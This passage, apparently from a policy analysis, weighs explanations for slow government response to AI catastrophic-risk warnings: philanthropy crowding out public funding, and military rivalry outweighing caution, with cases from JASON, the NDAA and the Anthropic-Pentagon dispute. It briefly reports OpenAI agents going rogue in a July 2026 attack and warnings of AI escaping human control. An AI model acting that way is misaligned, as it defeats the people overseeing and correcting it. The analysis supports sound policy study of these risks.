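A randomised experiment could directly measure the effects of the messenger and the evidence. Researchers would send legislators' offices the same short briefing, signed by Hinton, a company head or an unknown campaigner. Half the copies under each signature would describe the July break-in and half would leave it out. If requests for a meeting depended mainly on the signature, the messenger would matter more than the evidence, at least for gaining initial access.

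## The view that private philanthropy took the place of public institutions

Many of the organisations that issued the warnings depended on private grants. The Center for AI Safety, for example, received $5.2 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy about six months before it published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The response may therefore also have been slow because donors took over work that governments and universities would otherwise have done. Economists call this crowding-out, where private money or effort reduces what public or mainstream institutions would have supplied. Crowding-in is the opposite effect, in which private money draws public institutions into a field.

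People who blame philanthropy may be making any of four claims:

- Funding: private grants reduced the amount that governments spent.
- Reassurance: officials saw that somebody was working on the problem and felt free to ignore it.
- Talent: grants drew able people into a separate circle, away from universities and government.
- Reputation: the money tied the subject to one movement, effective altruism, and people who disliked the movement stayed away from the subject.

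Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and calculation to decide how money and careers can do the most good. A group of Oxford academics named it in 2011, and many in the movement came to see AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

### The crowd-out coefficient

Economists have a measure for the funding claim:

crowd-out coefficient = (public spending with private money − public spending without it) ÷ private money.

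A coefficient of −1 means that each private dollar replaces a public one, so the field gains no funding. A coefficient of zero means that private money does not change government spending, and a positive coefficient means that private money increases it (crowding-in).

Suppose donors give $40 million a year to a new field, and the government spends $4 million a year on it when it would eventually have spent $10 million without the donors. The coefficient is (4 − 10) ÷ 40, or −0.15, so each private dollar reduces public spending on the field by 15 cents. The field is still much better off, with $44 million a year instead of $10 million.

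Private money can crowd out public spending even when public spending rises. Suppose the government spent nothing on the field before the donors arrived and $4 million afterward, but would have spent $10 million without them. The donors crowded out $6 million of public spending, but an observer would probably call this crowding-in, because nobody can see what the government would have spent.

Most research on crowding-out is about whether government grants reduce private giving. In NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, the economist James Andreoni explains that a donor who cares only about how much a charity has to spend will give a dollar less for every dollar it gets from taxes. Real donors also enjoy giving and like to be seen doing it, so the effect is often smaller. An early American study found that donations fell by about 50 cents for each dollar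 of government money, a later one found 75 cents, and a Canadian one found close to a dollar. In the later American study and the Canadian one, roughly two thirds of the fall occurred because charities did less fundraising once they had a grant. If something similar happened in AI, it would probably be because researchers with private grants stopped applying for public ones, rather than because officials cut a budget.

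The results also depend heavily on method. *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), a review of earlier estimates, found that an extra dollar of government support was associated with a 64-cent drop in donations in experiments, but a 6-cent rise in data from outside the laboratory.

Fewer economists have studied the reverse effect, that of private gifts on public budgets, which is the one that matters for AI. *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* points out that a government may cut its support for a charity when donations rise, or may take the donations as a sign that the charity is good. It found no evidence that private donations affected government grants in either direction. This is some evidence against the funding claim, but the finding may not apply to a subject that had no public programme, because the charities studied already received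 public grants.

### How much donors have spent

Worldwide spending on AI safety was only about $9 million in 2017. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes how the field grew from a few private donors who supported Yudkowsky's institute. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. The next year Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, began a programme on AI risk. It had given $330 million to the field by 2023.

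Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, reported in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 guide for people seeking grants, gives rough figures for the main private funders:

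| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Others | about 30 | about 50 |

On these figures, Coefficient supplied about 72 percent of the private money in 2025 and will supply about 56 percent in 2026. Other figures give a much lower share. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 (about $9 billion to $15 billion) as on AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, of which Coefficient's $168 million would be between 22 and 37 percent. Estimates of Coefficient's own spending also differ, and *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*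 put it at $63.6 million in 2024. The estimates vary partly because there is no agreed definition of AI safety work.

Coefficient thinks the share is too large, whatever the exact figure. In the 2025 statement, it wrote that other donors could "correct our blind spots" and that the grants it recommended to them were typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones its main donors paid for.

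### Did the grants reduce public spending?

Public spending on catastrophic AI risk was close to zero before the large grants began, so donors cannot have displaced an existing programme. They could still have crowded out public funding, because governments might have started their own programmes if donors had stayed away. But anyone making this argument has to name a government that was about to start one, and in 2015 there was no obvious candidate.

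In the best-documented case, private money drew in public money. In February 2023 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of American academic research, invited proposals for a programme it ran jointly with Open Philanthropy and its main donors' foundation. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists a planned budget of $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy gave the NSF $5 million of this, so most of the planned money was public. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research* mentions a year of negotiation, which would mean that talks began in early 2022, well before ChatGPT. The NSF also barred employees of both foundations from taking part in any proposal.

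The programme was only partly about catastrophic risk. Its call for proposals mentioned systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what writers on alignment fear. But most of the 11 projects in the first round, which NSF said would share $10.9 million, concerned the reliability of systems such as self-driving cars, robots and power systems. The agency might have funded some of this work anyway under another heading. The programme's $15 million over two years was also small for an agency with an annual budget of nearly $10 billion.

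In Britain the government took the lead, inviting philanthropists and companies in 2025 to join a fund for alignment research. The fund's first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

The funding claim therefore has little support. Private money probably brought in a small amount of public money, and nobody has identified a public budget that shrank because of it.

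### Did donors reassure officials?

A government can also cut nothing and still assume that others are handling the problem. Bill Joy's colleagues gave him similar reassurance in 2000, 15 years before the large grants, so philanthropy did not create this attitude. Since then, no minister or legislator seems to have publicly cited private grants as a reason for doing nothing. This is only weak evidence against the claim that the grants reassured governments, because an official who has stopped thinking about a problem has little reason to explain why.

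The response to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an example of how much governments still left to private money. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to analyse what its agents had done, and one of them, Redwood Research, had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called such work "a really natural role for philanthropy to play", saying that government would not move as fast and companies should not regulate themselves. He said that Redwood's kind of expertise would clearly not exist without donors, and that regulators could later hire the people who had it.

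Berger is right about speed. Coefficient approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an AI safety institute 12 days after their first conversation, whereas the joint programme with the NSF took a year to negotiate. But that does not refute the reassurance claim, because a government that can rely on somebody faster has less reason to build its own expertise.

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, made a related point in a July 2026 debate with Berger, published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* Reich called government the "missing actor" in Silicon Valley's plans for its new fortunes. He argued that donors should fund long experiments and then ask a legislature to take over those that work, because even the richest donor cannot provide something to everyone forever. Berger replied that governments and markets neglect many public goods,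 such as a malaria vaccine, which mostly helps people who cannot vote in American elections. That reply is weaker for AI, since an AI catastrophe would also kill American voters.

Relying on donors also has practical risks. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical essay on AI safety funding, Redwood's annual revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, perhaps only because a grant had run out. Much of the new funding will come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that a fall in the value of those shares would shrink the budget for checking on AI companies, possibly when it was most needed.

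### Paying for Congress's staff

The best-known dispute about this money concerned Congress. In October 2023 Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and included nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

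The practice was legal and other organisations did it too, but critics saw a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, one of its officers sat on Anthropic's board, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought licences would protect the companies already in the lead. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of an ethics office for Congress, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

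Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or select people for their belief in long-term risks. Politico found a document from August 2022 saying that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, but that candidates did not need to hold any particular worldview. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said that licences would burden the largest companies most, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

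The critics complained that donors had too much influence over Congress, which is nearly the opposite of saying that donors let Congress ignore AI risk. Most of their evidence suggests that private funding increased government involvement ("crowding-in"). Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, and over $15 million in 2023 to the think tank RAND. Staff from both testified to senators about long-term AI risks that September. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that what he had heard "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

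Supporters and critics agreed that Congress had too few people who understood technology. The shortage dated back at least to the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, two decades before Open Philanthropy's AI programme. Fellows who cost Congress nothing could still have made it less willing to pay for its own experts, but the Senate Commerce Committee liked its fellow enough to hire them full time.

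The critics thought that if the fellows crowded anything out, it was concern about near-term harms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, feared that Congress would legislate on AI only once and then stop paying attention. His concern was reasonable, but it does not help explain why Congress neglected catastrophic risk.

### A separate circle

The talent claim starts from a fair description. Campos and Schiff explain that the field had no degree courses, recognised credentials or university departments when donors began funding it. So donors paid for online courses, forums where researchers shared work without peer review, and non-profits whose leaders had unusual backgrounds. Relatively few of the early researchers at Yudkowsky's institute and at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford were trained in technical AI research. Campos and Schiff cite a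 description of the resulting field as a "near-monoculture".

The separate, privately funded circle of people working on AI risk was at first more a result of neglect than a cause of it, since universities offered hardly any jobs they could have taken instead. But it could have prolonged the neglect. A university department changes when somebody inside it argues for a new subject, as David Krueger did in Montreal, and people who left for a non-profit could not do that.

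Donors also funded centres inside established institutions, including Bostrom's, which was part of Oxford University until it closed in 2024. Some people from the circle moved into government. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, went on to oversee technology and national security policy in the Biden White House before running RAND. Coefficient says that former students of courses it has funded now work at the United Nations and in the British and American governments, but it does not say how many.

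Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute, became its chief scientist, and then left to lead a non-profit called Resolution. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes the non-profit's pay as well above academic and non-profit norms. But in *Reflections on AISI* Irving gives family reasons for leaving the institute, calls it a favourite job, and urges others to apply there, so his move seems to be weak evidence that donors drew talent away from government.

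AI companies probably drew away more people than donors did. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that staff at one non-profit laboratory tripled or quadrupled their pay when companies hired them. Philanthropy had some part in this, because OpenAI began as a non-profit. Nine of the first ten researchers it approached agreed to join for a fraction of what they could have earned elsewhere. Critics of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant say it sped up OpenAI's progress, while defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money from somebody else.

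### The reputation of effective altruism

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of effective altruism's largest donors. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the loss to AI safety at roughly $32 million a year. The collapse also linked the movement with a well-known fraud shortly before politicians became interested in AI.

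Berger told Smith that the label "effective altruist" now "has a lot of baggage". The foundation said it changed its name because it now worked with many donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS that donors other than her and Moskovitz had supplied over $200 million of the money the foundation directed in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports a total of more than $1 billion.

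Coefficient's appeal for more funders contains better evidence for the reputation claim. In it, Coefficient admits that a donor's identity affects whom a policy group can persuade. It says that conservative groups benefit from recognisably conservative donors and European groups from European ones, and that some conservative groups may not suit its own main donors. For years, then, the largest source of money was badly placed to reach part of the political spectrum.

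AI ethics researchers, who mostly study near-term harms, were not won over either. Campos and Schiff consider them more natural allies than the AI companies for people worried about extreme risks. Yet Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models, sharply criticised the 2023 pause letter, although she had called for slower AI development. It is unclear how much of this hostility came from effective altruism's reputation. Venkatasubramanian, who called the warnings "speculative science fiction", might have said the same if a government had funded them.

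Heads of government do not seem to have minded the connection. Within a year of FTX's collapse, Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen both quoted a statement that an Open Philanthropy grantee had organised. They may have noticed Hinton's and Bengio's signatures without knowing who paid the organisers. The claim about reputation is still the best supported of the four, but mainly as it applies to conservatives and AI ethics researchers.

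### Comparisons that would settle more

The obvious way to test the funding claim is to compare countries. ERNOP (2026) summarises a study that compared government spending and individual giving in particular fields of welfare across 19 countries and found no link between the two amounts. A similar study of AI could compare when public programmes started in countries with a lot of private money and in comparable countries with little. The early start of government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain, which had much of the private money, is weak evidence against the claim because both countries also had leading AI companies, which would attract both donors and officials. Andreoni describes the same problem after natural disasters, when donors and governments both give more to the Red Cross without either causing the other to do so.

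A sudden change in private funding for reasons unrelated to AI would avoid this problem. The collapse of FTX, which suddenly cut private funding, was an almost ideal test. If donors had been holding governments back, public money should have started to replace what was lost. Governments did begin to spend more in 2023, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed, so the two effects cannot be separated.

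Private donors also supported AI ethics, and by 2017 one joint project of MIT and Harvard had raised $26 million from several foundations and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. According to Campos and Schiff, ethics then became a standard part of government documents on AI. So private money does not by itself keep governments out of a subject. AI ethics had more varied donors and no tie to a single movement, which fits the reputation claim, but the harms it studied were also documented.

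Grant records could provide a cleaner test. Andreoni and two colleagues studied applications for British lottery money in which two charities had similar scores but only one received a grant, and found that the grants did not simply replace other income. Researchers could make the same comparison if Coefficient gave them records of the university groups that narrowly won or missed its AI safety grants. If the groups that missed out later received more public money than the winners, private grants were displacing public ones. The comparison would cover only groups that applied, so it could not show whether a government would have started its own programme if Open Philanthropy had never existed.

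## Militaries and the view that rivalry outweighed the warning

Armed forces did not need philanthropic funding to study AI. They have public money, their own laboratories and a duty to look for dangers decades ahead. The US Department of Defense was as well placed as any established institution to study catastrophic AI risk early. On the rivalry view, defence officials understood the warning well enough, but they also valued advanced AI and were more afraid of a rival state getting it than of the technology itself.

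The view that rivalry outweighed the warning is right only if officials believed in the danger and still gave rivalry priority. Their belief is harder to show, because a government that thinks the danger is imaginary will build the same systems as one that believes in it and races anyway.

### How an issue becomes a security matter

Political scientists say an issue has been securitized when leaders have successfully presented it as a security matter. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) describe the process in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, and asks for urgent measures that ordinary politics would not allow. If the audience agrees, the government can justify secrecy, emergency powers or force. This can work even if the threat is not real.

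Leaders usually claim to protect a nation, but they can also claim to protect all of humanity, which scholars call macrosecuritization. The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears wrote his doctoral dissertation on why this so often fails, and a memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reproduces his summary. No world government can declare an emergency on everyone's behalf, so the great powers have to do it together, and their leaders hear two competing stories. One is that a technology threatens all of humanity, so states should restrain it jointly. The other is that a rival armed with the technology threatens the nation, so the nation should get it first. When the national story prevails, Sears wrote, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

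In his theory, the outcome depends on how stable the balance of power is, how strong the domestic groups behind each story are, and what leaders themselves believe about the threat. Sears studied three cases:

- Atomic energy, 1942 to 1946. The United States offered to put dangerous atomic work under an international authority, but wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up the bombs first, and the talks failed.
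- Biological weapons, 1968 to 1972. The powers agreed on a treaty banning them, but it had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union secretly kept a large programme.
- AI, from 2014.

Doubt about the danger may explain part of the atomic case. The journal article *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work. An online summary of it, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, explains that people disagreed at first about whether the bomb threatened humanity's future. President Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, states had come to depend on the weapons.

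Sears died in a fire in Montreal on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4 and before that year's open letters. He never saw how governments responded, so the years since his death are a fairer test of his theory than the cases he built it on.

### Objections to Sears

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond to an article in which Sears proposed making humanity's survival the goal of security policy. They ask who would count as humanity, since people have often excluded those they called savages. They add that speaking of one endangered species hides how unequally people cause and suffer from extreme risks.

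They also object to treating risks like threats. A threat is direct and close, whereas a risk is a condition that might lead to harm later, so emergency measures against risks could spread everywhere and never end. Their example is Bostrom's later paper on dangerous technologies, which they read as pointing towards surveillance of the whole planet. They doubt that ideas about security developed for states and their enemies can simply be applied on a larger scale, and they add that a powerful state could pass off its own interests as humanity's.

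Sears could accept most of this and still be right about why governments fail, because the objections mainly concern his remedy. But the last objection makes his theory harder to test, since leaders can tell both stories at once. In its AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, quotes a presidential order that presents American dominance in AI as a means "to promote human flourishing".

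Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, offer a competing explanation for why such efforts failed for nuclear weapons and climate change. They think policymakers treat humanity's time as endless and so find it hard to take its possible end seriously. If they are right, even great powers on good terms with each other would neglect these dangers.

### Racing towards a danger one believes in

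A simple calculation shows how a state could believe the warning and race anyway. Suppose two rival states each decide whether to hold back their AI programmes or race. A state that races alone gains 100, and the other loses 100. If both race, neither gains an advantage. The chance of a catastrophe that harms both is zero if neither races, 10 percent if one does and 15 percent if both do.

If the rival is racing, a state that joins in avoids a loss of 100 and raises the chance of catastrophe by only 5 percentage points. It will therefore race unless it thinks it would lose more than 2,000 in a catastrophe. If the rival is holding back, the state gains 100 by racing but raises the chance of catastrophe by 10 points, so racing is worthwhile only if it would lose less than 1,000 in a catastrophe.

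| Cost of a catastrophe to each state | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Race | Race |
| 1,500 | Hold back | Race |
| 3,000 | Hold back | Hold back |

The rivalry view describes states that put the loss from a catastrophe at around 1,500. If both race, each can expect to lose 225, and if both hold back, neither loses anything. But each will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same, so an agreement that both could verify might end the race. If they put the loss at 500, an agreement would achieve nothing, because each would gain by breaking it.

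These numbers are invented, but they show why racing is poor evidence of what a government believes. A state that thinks catastrophe is very unlikely will also race, whatever its rival does. Officials' statements about the danger are therefore more useful evidence than their budgets.

### The 2012 directive on autonomous weapons

In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human instructions. It required designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers had to test the weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials had to approve most fully autonomous ones before development and again before use. UN talks on such weapons began in 2014.

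So a defence institution had a binding rule on human control of machines ten years before ChatGPT, but its idea of control was narrower than that of the people warning about AI. The drafters listed many ways a weapon might fail, including coding errors, jamming, enemy hacking and operator mistakes. They also worried about losing control of a weapon to "unauthorized parties", but not about a system that pursues its own aims and resists correction.

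The mandate view explains this well, because armed forces already know how to handle reliability and command. Rivalry explains much less, since few American officials worried about a competitor in AI in 2012 and the Pentagon adopted its rule without waiting for any other state to do so.

### JASON dismisses the threat

The Pentagon's research and engineering office later asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who have long advised the US government, to study AI. In its January 2017 report, JASON wrote that claims of existential threats from AI seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* and a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, describe JASON's reasons.

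JASON separated AI, which performs particular tasks, from AGI, which it described as a humanlike ability to pursue long-term goals. In its view, the frightening predictions all came from AGI, a small research area that was getting much more attention than its progress deserved. Recent successes, such as the victory of Google's AlphaGo program at the board game Go, had come from deep neural networks, and JASON did not think they showed any breakthrough in general thinking.

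JASON also thought the word "autonomy" was confusing people. It could mean freedom of will, as in humans or AGI, or just the ability to follow complicated rules without help, as in "automatic". The Pentagon's weapons had only the second kind, and JASON considered them "not even a small step" towards the first.

But JASON was much more worried about whether anyone could check these systems. Deep neural networks were "almost unknowably intricate", and engineers had little intuition about how they might fail. The usual methods for verifying software might not work on them at all. JASON called this a serious issue, especially for lethal weapons, and a possible obstacle to the Pentagon's use of AI.

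JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* recommended that the Pentagon help to develop a proper discipline of AI engineering and keep its spending on AGI "modest" because the area was not advancing quickly. That advice is strong evidence that JASON did not believe AGI was near. If it had believed this and thought that a rival might get AGI first, it would have recommended spending more.

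JASON mistakenly treated AGI as a separate, slow-moving subject. The general-purpose systems that arrived a few years later came out of deep learning, which JASON had classed as ordinary AI. They also had deep learning's verification problem, which is close to the core argument's point that tests can give false comfort. JASON had accepted much of that point but applied it only to weapons.

The study's members acknowledged its limits. Their briefings were unclassified and came largely from academics, so the report reflects what university researchers thought at the time. The report was also only advisory, though the Pentagon told Motherboard that it read and carefully considered all of JASON's reports.

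### A second opinion six months later

In a July 2017 study for the director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan of Harvard wrote that "speculative but plausible hypotheses" suggested that general AI, and especially superintelligence, might be an existential threat to humanity (quoted in The Washington Times, 2017). They wanted policy to preserve America's technological lead, support peaceful uses of AI and reduce catastrophic risk. They recommended that the Pentagon and the intelligence services set up organisations dedicated to AI safety.

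JASON had mainly looked at current research. Six months later, AI had not changed much, but Allen and Chan were studying how it might eventually affect national security, and they expected governments to consider measures as drastic as those of the early nuclear age. From mid-2017, American intelligence officials had a report, written for one of their own agency heads, that took the danger seriously.

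The study gave at least as much attention to competition. According to Nextgov's *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change* (2017), the study urged the Pentagon to hold war games about AI and invest more in the technology because adversaries, "namely China", were doing so. Officials could act on that advice without deciding whether superintelligence was possible.

### Competition becomes the main subject

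On 20 July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018). Less than two months later, President Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would be "the ruler of the world", a remark quoted by CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank. In December 2017 the White House's security strategy acknowledged that AI carried risks but confirmed the commitment to investing in it, according to HDIAC's *The Future of Destruction*. The American defence strategy of January 2018 called for heavy investment in military AI.

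Rivalry had become a major influence on policy by then, but there is little sign that policymakers believed in a catastrophe and let rivalry outweigh that belief. Lawfare's *Great Power Competition and the AI Revolution* (2017) described superintelligence as worth discussing but "a relatively distant possibility", and focused on how ordinary military AI could upset the balance between the powers. An analyst with this view could favour competition without ignoring any danger that seemed close.

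Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with Eric Schmidt, who had dismissed the danger from superintelligent AI two years earlier, as its chairman. The commission's final report of March 2021 warned that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in the age of AI. The commission's *AI in Context* describes more general AI as one line of research among several, and describes a fundamental difference between existing systems and human abilities.

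Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted 696 references to China in the commission's report. (They date it to 2019, when the commission published a shorter interim report.) They also labelled passages by theme and compared the results with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI:

| Share of labelled passages | Commission's report | 2023 executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Militarisation | 10.67% | 1.60% |
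| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

Some of this difference reflects the commission's job, since Congress had asked it about national security. Its position on autonomous weapons is better evidence for the rivalry view. The commission opposed a worldwide ban, partly because it expected Russia and China to make empty promises, so distrust of rivals helped defeat a proposal for restraint. But the proposal concerned weapons that kill without a human decision, and the commission did not weigh the risk of losing control over superintelligence in the same way.

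The commission did recommend that the United States declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and ask Russia and China to do the same. In terms of the calculation above, it thought this danger worth avoiding whatever the rivals did.

### AGI enters defence law

After ChatGPT's release, people in and around defence institutions began to write directly about catastrophe. Mandel (2023), a scientist at Canada's defence research agency, studied the subject in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*. An essay in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, called superintelligent AI "realistic" and a threat to all of humanity. In March 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI, which the State Department had hired to assess the danger, warned of a possible "extinction-level threat to the human species", as OODA Loop reported. None of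 these works stated an armed force's policy.

A year later the think tank RAND testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million top programmers. His five problems included new weapons, shifts in power between states, and AI that acts on its own and escapes human control.

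In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon (Rounds (2025)). The version that became law in December, US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), has a vaguer name and a broader subject. It requires the secretary of defense to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, lead the committee, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. It must meet at least every three months and submit its report by 31 January 2027.

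The law gives the committee six duties:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI, and for reducing its risks.
2. Forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI.
3. Assess how adversaries might use AI, and whether they are pursuing AGI.
4. Study how advanced AI would affect the Pentagon's own networks and future commanders.
5. Develop a strategy for adopting it that considers how humans could override it.
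6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, and plan defences.

No earlier American law had given such senior officers responsibility for AGI, and the fifth duty comes close to addressing the fear of losing control. But the override is part of a strategy for adopting AI, and the law requires human decision-making only "to the extent practical". The "threat landscape" that the committee has to analyse covers only what adversaries might do with AI. Congress left AGI undefined, though Lawfare notes that an earlier version of the bill defined it.

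The rest of the act is similar. It contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them meant to speed up its adoption (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Legislators linked the committee to competition with China, as Senator Jim Banks did in a March 2026 letter to the Pentagon (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026).

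The Department of War went further in its January 2026 strategy. It described the military's adoption of AI as "a race" and told officials to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. This is the most direct evidence for the rivalry view in any of these documents, because the department acknowledged a version of the danger and ranked it below the risk of delay. It does not prove that the department expected a catastrophe, since "imperfect alignment" could mean only that a system sometimes gives bad answers.

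By May the Pentagon was describing its goal as an "AI-first fighting force", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (2026) reports on a survey, published in September, in which dozens of current and former government officials put the chance of people losing control of AI at 10 percent or more. Nearly half of all the respondents were serving or had served in the Defense Department. Dozens of people cannot represent an organisation of nearly three million, and some of them had already left government. But the survey shows that people with defence experience could take the danger seriously while the department was rushing to adopt AI.

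### The dispute with Anthropic

The same January strategy required the Pentagon to include terms allowing "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems.

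The courts have disagreed about this. A federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. TNW reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that the company had asked for a new hearing in October.

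Part of Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was that current models are not reliable enough for them, which is close to JASON's 2017 warning. The government was also worried about control, but about a company controlling military systems. This resembles the concern about unauthorized parties in the 2012 directive more than a fear of the AI itself.

The dispute is weaker evidence of rivalry than it may seem, because a military with no rival would still object to a supplier deciding which lawful operations it could carry out. But the dispute made caution riskier for other AI companies, which have seen what can happen to a supplier that insists on limits.

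### Chinese military and party writing

If rivalry is the explanation, similar pressures should appear in China, but the evidence there is thinner because the armed forces publish little about their plans. The 2017 national plan called for AI to be safe and controllable and for China to lead in it. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the analyst Elsa Kania described Chinese military writers who expected combat to become too fast for people to follow and saw this mainly as a change China's armed forces had to prepare for.

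Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and warfare for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). In them, Chinese defence experts worried about poor data, weak testing and whether commanders could trust the systems. Like the Pentagon in 2012, they mostly described control as a problem of reliability and command. Two rival militaries therefore treated the danger as the same familiar kind of problem, which fits the mandate view.

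In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, considered it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

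The warning may partly serve China's interests, because China has fewer advanced chips than the United States and would probably lose less from an agreement to slow down. But Qiushi is written mainly for party officials, so the message was probably not aimed only at Washington. The essay shows that party officials could read about the danger as a serious possibility by late 2026, but it does not show that China's armed forces had changed any plan because of it.

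### Promises about human control

The United States and China have made some promises about military AI. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much by agreeing, since neither military wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake.

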